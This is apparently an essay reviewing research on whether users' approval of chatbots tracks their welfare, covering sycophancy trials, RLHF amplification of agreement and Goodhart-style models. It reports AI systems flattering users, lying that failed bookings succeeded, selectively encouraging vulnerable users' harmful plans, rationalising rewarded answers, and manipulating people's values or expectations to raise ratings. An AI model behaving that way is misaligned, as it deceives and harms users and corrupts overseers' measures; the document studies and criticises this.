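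The supervisor also made mistakes, despite having access to the evidence. Of the conversations it accepted among the 150 that the panel had rated, 47.6% had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150. It gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, although it had access to the record of the missing change. Its average scores ranked the 25 configurations almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.94, but when two configurations had similar success rates, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time.

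A chatbot assessing Dana's welfare is in the same position as the shopper. It can read what she types every evening, but it can't see whether her sister has stopped calling, and there is no database of how her life should be going.

Task completion reflects only part of a person's welfare, so researchers have to look beyond the task to find out whether people are better off. A shop's chatbot could correctly process the tenth order this month from someone who is going into debt. A customer can also get the right T-shirt after an hour of humiliating treatment, which is one reason Bodhwani and colleagues recommend checking both satisfaction and success.

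### Two weeks without AI

Comparing people who use AI with those who don't doesn't reliably show what AI does to their lives, because the two groups differ in other ways. Lonely people, for example, may use AI more because they are lonely. A survey of users, such as Anthropic's, has the same problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided it by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices. Those who kept to the rules were paid at a rate of $40 a week.

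Among participants, 84% used ChatGPT most often to get things done rather than for company. Relationships or personal reflection came up in only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected.

Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations), met people in person more often (0.18) and felt more supported by others (0.10). The time they spent working did not differ significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, when they were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

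These effects are small. A drop of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person of median loneliness to about the 46th percentile, and a drop of 0.16 to the 44th. The researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so their estimates are imprecise. The published significance level implies that the true reduction during the experiment could plausibly be anything from 0.01 to 0.19. The researchers found no significant change in people's emotional state or in broader measures of well-being.

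Dropout and participants' expectations may also have affected the results. In the two-week group 86% completed the final survey, compared with only 74% in the one-day group, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The researchers got similar results after correcting statistically for the missing answers. Participants also knew whether they were going without AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable, which could have influenced their answers in a way that no statistical correction can remove.

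Participants' accounts suggest how the effect could arise. About 8% of those in the two-week group who described their social lives said they had gone to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Nearly a fifth had looked for more social contact in general. If this explanation is right, the effect could arise even when ChatGPT gives good answers. Someone who gets a good recipe from it would probably give it a thumbs-up, but her rating won't show that she would otherwise have phoned her mother.

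The experiment didn't measure satisfaction with ChatGPT's answers, so it can't show that the most satisfied users had the most to gain from stopping. It also concerns general assistants, and AI built for another purpose may have the opposite effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial at several institutions in which students who used a mental-health AI became less lonely over time and felt a stronger sense of belonging than a control group, though these effects were also very small, with standardised coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04.

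### Liking an AI more than it helps

Other trials have measured liking and benefit in the same people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The AI endorsed the actions of half the participants and disapproved of the actions of the other half.

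People whose AI had sided with them felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the AI's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where most readers of an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. Flattering answers reduced their willingness to make amends by 21% in one experiment and 28% in the other. Telling them that an answer came from a human instead of an AI did not significantly change this effect.

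These results are evidence about welfare only to the extent that making amends would have been good for the people concerned. It probably would have been in the imagined conflicts, but in the real ones the researchers heard only one side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral AI, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving AI making people more contrite rather than the flattering one making them more stubborn.

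In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral AI and ran a longer test. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions over three weeks, or to a group without AI. After their sessions, people with the flattering AI felt better and more understood than those with the neutral one, and found the conversations more helpful.

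Outside the conversations, people with the flattering AI felt no better understood by other people, and their general mood was no better. They were less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the effect was again small (0.20 standard deviations) and the researchers had listed the measure as exploratory. They had also chosen topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so everyday use may have weaker effects.

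A company that let people choose a version would still have ended up with the flattering one. When another 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who preferred it tended to say they did so because it understood them best, and they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

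Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied friendliness rather than flattery. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create versions that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in their bond with the user, while the least relationship-seeking were cold and formal. In the study, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

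At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the formal versions more engaging. Meanwhile, attachment grew. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more of them intended to seek company from AI in future. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

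After a month, the two groups' emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a tiny benefit or harm. The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 and not statistically significant. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, so a system that recorded their mood at that moment would have wrongly reported that their lives had improved.

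When approval and benefit diverged in these trials, it was mostly because approval rose while benefit stayed the same. There is less evidence that users became worse off, although Anthropic has found higher approval of conversations that could undermine users' judgement.

### The case for trusting users

Users can reasonably object when researchers discount their judgment of whether they are better off. Users know what they were trying to achieve, what they have already tried and what else is going on in their lives, and an outsider usually knows little of this. Language models often misjudge even how a person feels, so they are in a poor position to overrule her about what is good for her.

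Several of the same studies show that people judge the help they get from AI better than one might think. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues could tell pleasant from useful. They enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions more but didn't rate them as more helpful, and this hardly changed over the month. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with genuine answers than with made-up ones. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people rated AI support above human support mainly when they had chosen AI themselves. Choosing may have raised their expectations, but people may also know which kind of support suits them.

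The trials' results also depend on what researchers decided to measure. Almost everyone agrees that loneliness is bad, but a user might accept slightly more of it in return for the hours ChatGPT saves her. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues can't show that she is wrong. It also left out everyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may benefit most from AI.

Anderson and colleagues want developers to train models for users' long-term well-being. They take the charge of paternalism seriously, accepting that any such training builds in contested values and that a model's disagreement can become coercive. They therefore propose an optional mode in which users choose whether the AI should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them like a coach. The model would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could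 always overrule it. This answers much of the objection, but they concede that default settings and the names of the options would still steer people.

Critics can reject approval as a measure of welfare without wanting to override users' choices. A company can leave a user free to talk to its chatbot every evening and still refuse to count her thumbs-up as evidence that she is doing well. Her right to decide how to live doesn't make her rating a valid measure of her welfare, just as a patient's right to refuse a blood test doesn't show that he is healthy. The distinction is harder to maintain in practice because companies act on what they measure. If a company replaced approval with its own welfare score and trained its chatbot to raise that score, it would be steering users by a standard they had never agreed to.

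One can often criticise a user's approval of flattery without appealing to anyone else's values. Cheng and colleagues found that participants frequently called the flattering AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". Many of them apparently wanted an impartial opinion and believed they had received one. A person who asks for honest advice and unknowingly gets flattery has not got what she wanted, so discounting her approval respects her wishes more than accepting it would. This argument doesn't apply to someone who knows she is being flattered and enjoys it.

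### When satisfaction is good evidence

Satisfaction is good evidence of benefit when users see the result before they rate it, can recognise a good result, and bear most of the consequences themselves. Code that a user can run immediately meets these conditions, and so does a funnier birthday message, which the person who asked for it can judge better than anyone else.

Anderson and colleagues also list summarizing among the tasks where immediate approval is a reasonable goal. That is true if the reader knows the original text. But someone who asked for a summary to avoid reading the original can judge whether it is clear, not whether it left out a clause that matters to her.

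A company could solve some of these problems by asking users again later. The customer with the wrong T-shirt will find out within a week, and a person who took career advice may know after a year whether it was good. Later answers can also correct for novelty, as they did when the appeal of relationship-seeking AI faded over twenty sessions.

Waiting doesn't help when users never discover the mistake. Bodhwani and colleagues describe a mathematics problem in which 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times, which makes 330 passes. An AI tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 and congratulated the learner, who rated the conversation 10 out of 10. Of 31 tutoring conversations that people had rated 8 or higher, 12 ended with a wrong answer. The mistake was visible in the conversation, but people who need a tutor often can't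 spot such mistakes. In the study of refusals, participants also preferred made-up answers to an admission that the AI couldn't answer, so training a system only on their ratings would have rewarded it for making things up.

Users have the most difficulty judging effects they could detect only by comparing their lives with ones they didn't lead. When Zhao and colleagues asked the people who had given up AI for two weeks how their social lives had changed, 42% described little or no change. They may well have been right about themselves, since the average effect was small and could be seen only by comparing them with another group. In a year's time, Dana could say whether she misses her sister, but not whether they would be speaking again if the chatbot had disagreed with her.

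## How does training on approval distort judgements of welfare?

Dana would probably have given her chatbot a lower rating that evening if it had told her that her sister might have a point. A developer who trains on ratings like hers teaches the next version to take her side, whether or not they mean to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that training gives a system an incentive for any behaviour that raises its reward, including influencing people in ways nobody planned. The paper adds that a system doesn't always act on its incentives, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

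People approve of an answer partly because it helps them and partly for other reasons, such as flattery. A preference model that learns to predict approval therefore rewards both. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers with the highest predicted approval, many of which please people without helping them. The assistant may also come to use approval as its own standard when it judges how a user is doing, which would distort its judgements of welfare. Researchers have good evidence that approval training changes how assistants behave, but much less that it changes how they judge welfare.

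### How much of a gain in approval is welfare?

Suppose the approval *A* that an answer receives is the sum of *W*, its effect on the user's welfare, and *B*, everything else that affects her rating:

A = W + B

*B* is the error in approval as a measure of welfare. It is positive for an answer that flatters and negative for one that helps but stings. Assume that *W* and *B* are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero. For normal variables, the best estimate of *W* from *A* is a straight line with slope cov(W, A)/var(A). Because *W* and *B* are independent, the covariance of *W* and *A* is just var(W), and the variance of *A* is var(W) + var(B). So the expected welfare effect of an answer with approval *a* is

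E[W | A = a] = a × var(W) / (var(W) + var(B))

If var(W) is 1 and var(B) is 4, the fraction is one fifth. So an answer that scores 5 points above average on approval is, on average, 1 point better for the user and 4 points more pleasing for other reasons.

Training selects such answers. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest approval. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of approval here is √5, or about 2.24, so the chosen answer scores about 5.6, of which 1.1 is welfare. Choosing the answer with the highest welfare instead would have gained about 2.5 in welfare.

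Approval can be a fairly good guide to welfare and still have this problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the correlation between a measure and a goal under these assumptions as 1/√(1 + var(B)/var(W)), which is 0.45 in the example. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to the goal once people aim at the measure.

In this simple model, training on approval still makes people better off, though by far less than the ratings suggest. But it can make them worse off if what pleases people tends to be bad for them. The slope then becomes (var(W) + cov(W, B)) / (var(W) + var(B) + 2cov(W, B)). With a variance of 1 for *W* and 4 for *B*, it is negative whenever their correlation is below −0.5. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that this can't happen for normal variables if the error varies less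 than the goal, but the proof doesn't apply to this example because the error varies more.

Welfare can also fall because preference models misjudge unfamiliar answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treated one model's scores as the truth, trained other models to predict them, and then optimised answers for the predicted scores. The true score rose and then fell, which the formula above doesn't allow. The paper attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike those the predictors had learned from. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, a preference model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

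That experiment left out the error that matters most here, the gap between what raters mark as good and what people really want. The paper gives the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Even if its preference model had predicted the raters' judgements perfectly, the hand would still not have been holding the ball.

### Why a judge of approval can't see the shortfall

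A judge trained on the same approval data would miss this problem even if it predicted every rating correctly. In the example, approval has a normal distribution with a variance of 5. It would have the same distribution if var(W) were 4 and var(B) were 1, in which case four fifths of every gain would be welfare. The developer could not distinguish the two cases from ratings alone, however many there were. The judge would predict a gain of 5.6 in approval whether users' welfare had risen by 1.1 or 4.5. To find out which, the developer would need separate evidence about *W*, such as later interviews with some of the users.

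*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained to predict whether users of its chatbot would put a heart on an answer, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The model was a very accurate judge of approval, with scores that correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often people gave hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. The researchers then trained chatbots to earn hearts and to score well with two other models, which had learned from expert raters to judge helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version that wasn't trained to earn them.

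But the chatbot's helpfulness and safety scores fell. When training put too much weight on hearts, chatbots also learned to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart predictor alone would have shown a large and accurately measured improvement, much as judges of simulated customer service could track satisfaction without detecting failed tasks. Han and colleagues advise against relying on the predictor alone because it mainly captures positive tone. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. That is evidence that hearts predict engagement, but continued use, like Dana's return every evening, doesn't show that a user is better off.

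ChatGPT's users experienced a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when an update made the chatbot validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in standard evaluations, and users in a small live test liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. Because several changes were made at once, nobody can say how much the thumbs data contributed.

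### How a slight preference for agreement grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy narrowly, as the probability that a model endorses a false belief that the user has stated or hinted at.

In the standard kind of preference model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters choose an answer that agrees with a mistaken user over one that corrects her 60% of the time, agreeing earns ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more reward. Training then reweights the model's answers:

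new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here *r* is the reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose raters modestly prefer agreement, so that all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all corrections earn 0.41 less. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. A model that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time before training would do so 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10.

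Training on approval doesn't always make a model more agreeable, even if raters usually prefer agreement. Under weak optimisation, the effect depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, so a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative and training makes the model correct people more often. Training also can't amplify agreement with a false belief if the model never endorses that belief.

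Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available preference models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the preference models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so correction was favoured on most. The researchers also had a model produce several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on questions where agreement earned the higher reward, and less likely to on the rest. This is strong evidence that whether such selection increases or reduces agreement depends on what raters reward.

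The researchers suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because askers tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe. They haven't tested this, but Dana is in that position whenever she gives a thumbs-up to advice about her own quarrel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to shifts in the raters' state, and proposes a way to audit preference data for these shifts.

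Sycophancy can directly bias an assessment of welfare towards what people say about how they are doing. If a user writes, "I'm so much happier since I stopped seeing her, aren't I?", a sycophantic model would agree, whether or not the user is happier. The bias can also make an assessment too harsh. If another user writes that he is a failure and everyone would be better off without him, a model that defers to his view would rate his life as worse than it is.

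Sycophancy is hard to detect by comparing a model's assessments with users' self-reports. If a user says she is fine in the chat and again in a questionnaire, a model that simply repeats her opinion will look accurate. Researchers usually test for sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion. They could similarly have a model assess the same transcript with and without the user's verdict on her own life. A large difference would suggest that the model was relying on her verdict more than on what she had described, although some reliance is reasonable, since she knows things about her life that the transcript leaves out.

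### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the full account of Anthropic's disempowerment study mentioned earlier, also examines which real conversations users approved of. The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,000 or so for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", each as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe".

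| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | How often severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's view of right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases of each of the three kinds occurred at a rate below 1 in 1,000, and mild cases at between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by flattering them and confirming what they already thought, and the beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling, which closely matches Dana's evenings.

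The word "potential" matters because the researchers could see what Claude and the user wrote, but rarely what the user went on to believe or do. They found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice don't always come back to say so.

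Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-ups was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, and likewise for value judgements and actions. When there were signs of actual distortion, ratings were well below average if users had made value judgements or taken actions that didn't reflect their own values. For example, some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then told Claude that it "wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average where users had come to hold false beliefs, because people who don't realise they have been misled have no reason to complain.

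Part of this contrast arises because the researchers recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. So the low ratings show that some users changed their minds, but not how many of those who acted on bad advice eventually did. The comparison also includes only people who chose to rate a conversation, and it can't show how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same message.

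Another concern is the quality of Claude's ratings. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of them fell within one severity level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A judge that always answered "mild" would meet it whenever the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate", which would be 75% of the time if the four levels were equally common. Claude's ratings matched the human's exactly in 74% of cases. The comparison covered only 50 conversations, each rated by one person on seven scales. The researchers also found no genuine example of distorted value judgements, so they had none against which to check their detector for actual cases.

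One-level errors matter because the approval comparison depends on the line between "mild" and "moderate". Random errors would mostly make flagged and unflagged conversations look more alike, so the true gap in approval could be larger than the measured one. But if Claude was more likely to flag warm, enthusiastic conversations, that could explain some of the gap. Severe cases are so rare that a few false alarms per ten thousand conversations would change their rate considerably, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

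The researchers also tested whether a preference model would pass users' tastes on to Claude. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the answer that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that users' approval passes straight into training. The preference model had learned to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' preference for being agreed with, but it didn't correct the problem. The model that classified the answers sometimes rated nearly identical ones differently, and the researchers warn that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

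### Harm to the few who reward it

An average over all users can hide a system that behaves badly towards a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training can produce such a system in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and the simulated users told it they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again.

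When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to give it. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward it, and described those users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. If it had encouraged everyone, it would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so it could get the most approval by telling the two groups apart. The results were similar when the researchers marked the 2% by a different trait.

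On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to stop the behaviour. In another setting, a chatbot that booked tickets with a faulty tool learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk customers out of travelling.

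The users in these experiments were artificial, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. The experiments show that a model can learn in training to find such users if they exist, but not how many real people would reward harm. Llama 3 8B is also very weak by current standards, though some larger models of the time behaved similarly.

Williams and colleagues asked a chatbot trained on approval to write out its reasoning before it answered. When it encouraged a user's harmful plan, it almost always justified this by claiming that it was good for the user. It did so even when the researchers had made that claim as hard as possible to defend, and it sometimes misread what the user had written. The training hadn't involved any written reasoning, so it had never directly rewarded these justifications. In effect, the chatbot was producing false assessments of welfare that supported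 whatever had earned it approval.

### Reasoning towards the rewarded answer

Motivated reasoning means starting from the conclusion you want and looking for arguments that support it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) measured how it develops in a language model during training. They trained Llama 3 8B to reason in writing. In one of five settings, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending a safe option, a risky option, a small reward now or a larger reward later. After each round of training, they gave it written principles that called for the opposite of the behavior they had rewarded.

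In all five settings, the model followed the principles less as training went on, and its reasoning became more strained. In one case it concluded that writing a racist essay would benefit society, because angry readers would do more to fight racism. The same pattern appeared whether the researchers had rewarded caution or risk, so the cause seems to be the conflict between reward and principle rather than anything specific to harmful requests. The reasoning also sometimes led a small model that was checking the answers to approve ones it had rejected when shown the answers alone.

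A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave the same score as one of the researchers in 27 of 50 cases and was within one point in 46. The main experiment also asked the tested model to say which answer it thought correct before going through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterwards. When the researchers simply told it to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

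These results suggest how a principle such as "serve the user's long-term interests" could fail without the model openly rejecting it. A model that had learned to side with Dana could reason that she needs support, that support means agreement, and that agreeing with her about her sister is therefore in her interest.

### Has the judgement changed, or only the behaviour?

A waiter who praises every dish to customers may still know that the fish is bad, and tell a friend so. Similarly, a chatbot could flatter Dana in conversation and still give an accurate answer if a researcher asked how she was doing. A sincere assessment, in this sense, is the system's best estimate when it isn't talking to the person and has nothing to gain by pleasing her. Almost all the evidence above concerns what models do when users are there to reward them. (A system could also judge correctly that someone is doing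 badly and report otherwise, but that is a separate problem.)

The strongest evidence that training distorts models' sincere assessments is the reasoning that models wrote in experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Howe and Carroll. In both experiments, the models seemed to misjudge the situation, not merely describe it flatteringly. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its answer. Models may write justifications because such answers usually come with justifications in the text they learned from. The models in these experiments were also writing their reasoning while advising someone, so it may be part of how they perform that role rather than a sincere assessment.

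Some evidence, however, shows that a model trained on approval can still see some difference between a pleased user and one who is doing well. Claude Opus 4.5 was trained partly on human feedback, yet users had rated the conversations it flagged as risky more highly than average. It was following detailed written criteria and reading other people's conversations, but a company would use it as an assessor in the same way.

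Existing tests of accuracy don't consistently show models overestimating welfare either. In the two-week trial of a supportive chat agent, Claude Opus 4.8 underestimated how much better people felt after conversations, whereas a model that equated pleasing people with helping them should have overestimated it. Newer models reading accounts of emotional events tended to miss hope and gratitude. Language models do overestimate the life satisfaction of people who rate their lives at 4 or below, but so does linear regression, which isn't trained on approval. But these studies weren't designed to test for approval bias and mostly measured moods or survey answers, so they provide little evidence about people whom a chatbot has pleased without helping.

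### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to have a model assess the same transcripts before and after approval training. Researchers would start with a model that can follow instructions but hasn't yet learned from people's preferences, and make two copies. They would train one on approval and the other for just as long on a reward unrelated to approval, such as whether its code runs. The original and both copies would then score how well the user in each transcript was doing, from 0 to 10. The second copy is needed because any further training might shift a model's scores.

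The conversations should come from a different chatbot, so that no version rates its own responses. They should also come from people whose later welfare the researchers have measured separately from any rating of the chat. The trials of flattering AI described earlier would be a good source, because they measured both liking and benefit.

A general rise in scores after approval training would not be enough to show the bias, because the original model's scores might have been too low. If approval training does cause the bias, then among people who were no better off, scores should rise more for those who enjoyed their conversations than for those who didn't, and this gap should be larger in the approval-trained copy than in the other. If the changes in a model's scores for single transcripts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 900 conversations in each group would usually be enough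 to detect a gap of 0.2 points. Testing whether the gap is larger in one copy than in the other might need more.

Shapira and colleagues compared versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the later one agreed with mistaken users more often. Having both versions assess users' welfare from transcripts would require no new training. Separating the effect of approval from that of training in general would also require a copy trained without rewarding approval.

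### Do written principles solve the problem?

Developers can reply that this account of training is outdated. Sharma and colleagues note that companies now also train assistants on examples generated from written specifications or constitutions, which can tell a model to consider people's long-term interests as well as their immediate approval. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. If a model learns that good answers serve the user over time, it should be less likely to confuse her approval with her welfare.

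The reply has merit, but having principles doesn't ensure that a model follows them. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic update. Howe and Carroll's model learned to twist its principles, but they had only put these in its instructions and hadn't trained it to follow them. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about companies that do train models to follow principles. Human feedback is still central to training, according to Sharma and colleagues. They found that, among conversations users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't establish why, and the cause may have been a change in who left feedback.

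How much the principles help depends on who applies them, as the earlier example can show. Suppose the developer adds a second score, *P*, from an AI that grades each answer against the written principles. The grader is imperfect, so *P* = W + E, where *E* is its own error, with a variance of 1. If *E* is independent of *B*, the combined reward is

A + P = 2W + B + E

Its variance is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, so its correlation with welfare is 2/√9, or 0.67, compared with 0.45 for approval alone. With 100 answers to choose from, the expected gain in welfare rises from 1.1 to 1.7.

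If the grader was itself trained on approval and makes the same mistake as the users, then *P* = W + B + E. The combined reward becomes 2W + 2B + E, with a variance of 4 + 16 + 1 = 21, and its correlation with welfare is 2/√21, or 0.44. The principles then add nothing, however well they are written. Developers could check for this by having the grader score messages that users sent on a chatbot's advice and later regretted, with no mention of the regret. If it rates the messages as favourably as the users did at first, it probably makes the same mistake.

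## What if the system can change the feelings it measures?

If a chatbot reports that Dana is satisfied when she isn't, a questionnaire would reveal the mistake. But the chatbot also talks to her every evening, so it can change how she feels about her life. If it persuades her to settle for less, its report becomes true, and the questionnaire will confirm it.

### Two ways to raise a rating

Suppose Dana rates her social life once a month, and her rating depends on how far her situation falls short of her expectations:

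rating = 10 − (expectations − situation)

The rating can't go above 10. Her situation is a 3, because she has stopped seeing her sister and two of her friends. She expects an 8, so she gives a rating of 5. The chatbot's reward is the sum of her ratings over the next two months.

The chatbot could help her make up with her sister. In the first month nothing improves, and the awkward phone calls lower her rating by a point, to 4. In the second month her situation rises to 6 and she gives a rating of 8. Or the chatbot could tell her that most families drift apart and that one good listener is enough for anybody. Her expectations then fall to 5 in the first month and 3 in the second, while her situation stays the same.

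| What the chatbot does | Rating, month 1 | Rating, month 2 | Total reward | Her situation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Helps her make up with her sister | 4 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Lowers her expectations | 8 | 10 | 18 | 3 |

Training on this reward would therefore push the chatbot towards lowering Dana's expectations. It could then correctly report that she is satisfied. Comparing the report with her own answer would reveal no error, even though her situation had not improved.

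Measuring over a different period doesn't help much. If only the first month counted, lowering her expectations would still score higher, 8 to 4. Now suppose the period is longer and making up with her sister brings her situation to 8 by the third month. Both approaches then score 10 every month, and lowering her expectations keeps its six-point lead permanently. It would lose that lead if her expectations went back up to 8 in the third month and stayed there, but the chatbot could lower them again.

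In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws the same contrast between improving someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A system can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but it can't learn whether Bob should vote for her by trial and error. Christiano predicts that machine learning will widen the gap between how well we pursue easily measured goals and how well we pursue other goals, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. He also expects people to keep up for a while by noticing the failures and improving their measures.

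### How easily can a chatbot change what people value?

The example assumes that lowering Dana's expectations is quick and easy. This matters because Carroll and colleagues explain in their paper on manipulation that a system often has an incentive to change people if that is easy, but little incentive if it is difficult.

One experiment suggests that it can be fairly easy for a system to change the feelings it measures. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of certain acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then had the participants discuss some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and others with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated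 an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, average ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 by their return. For the 26 people with ratings it had tried to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot didn't change significantly.

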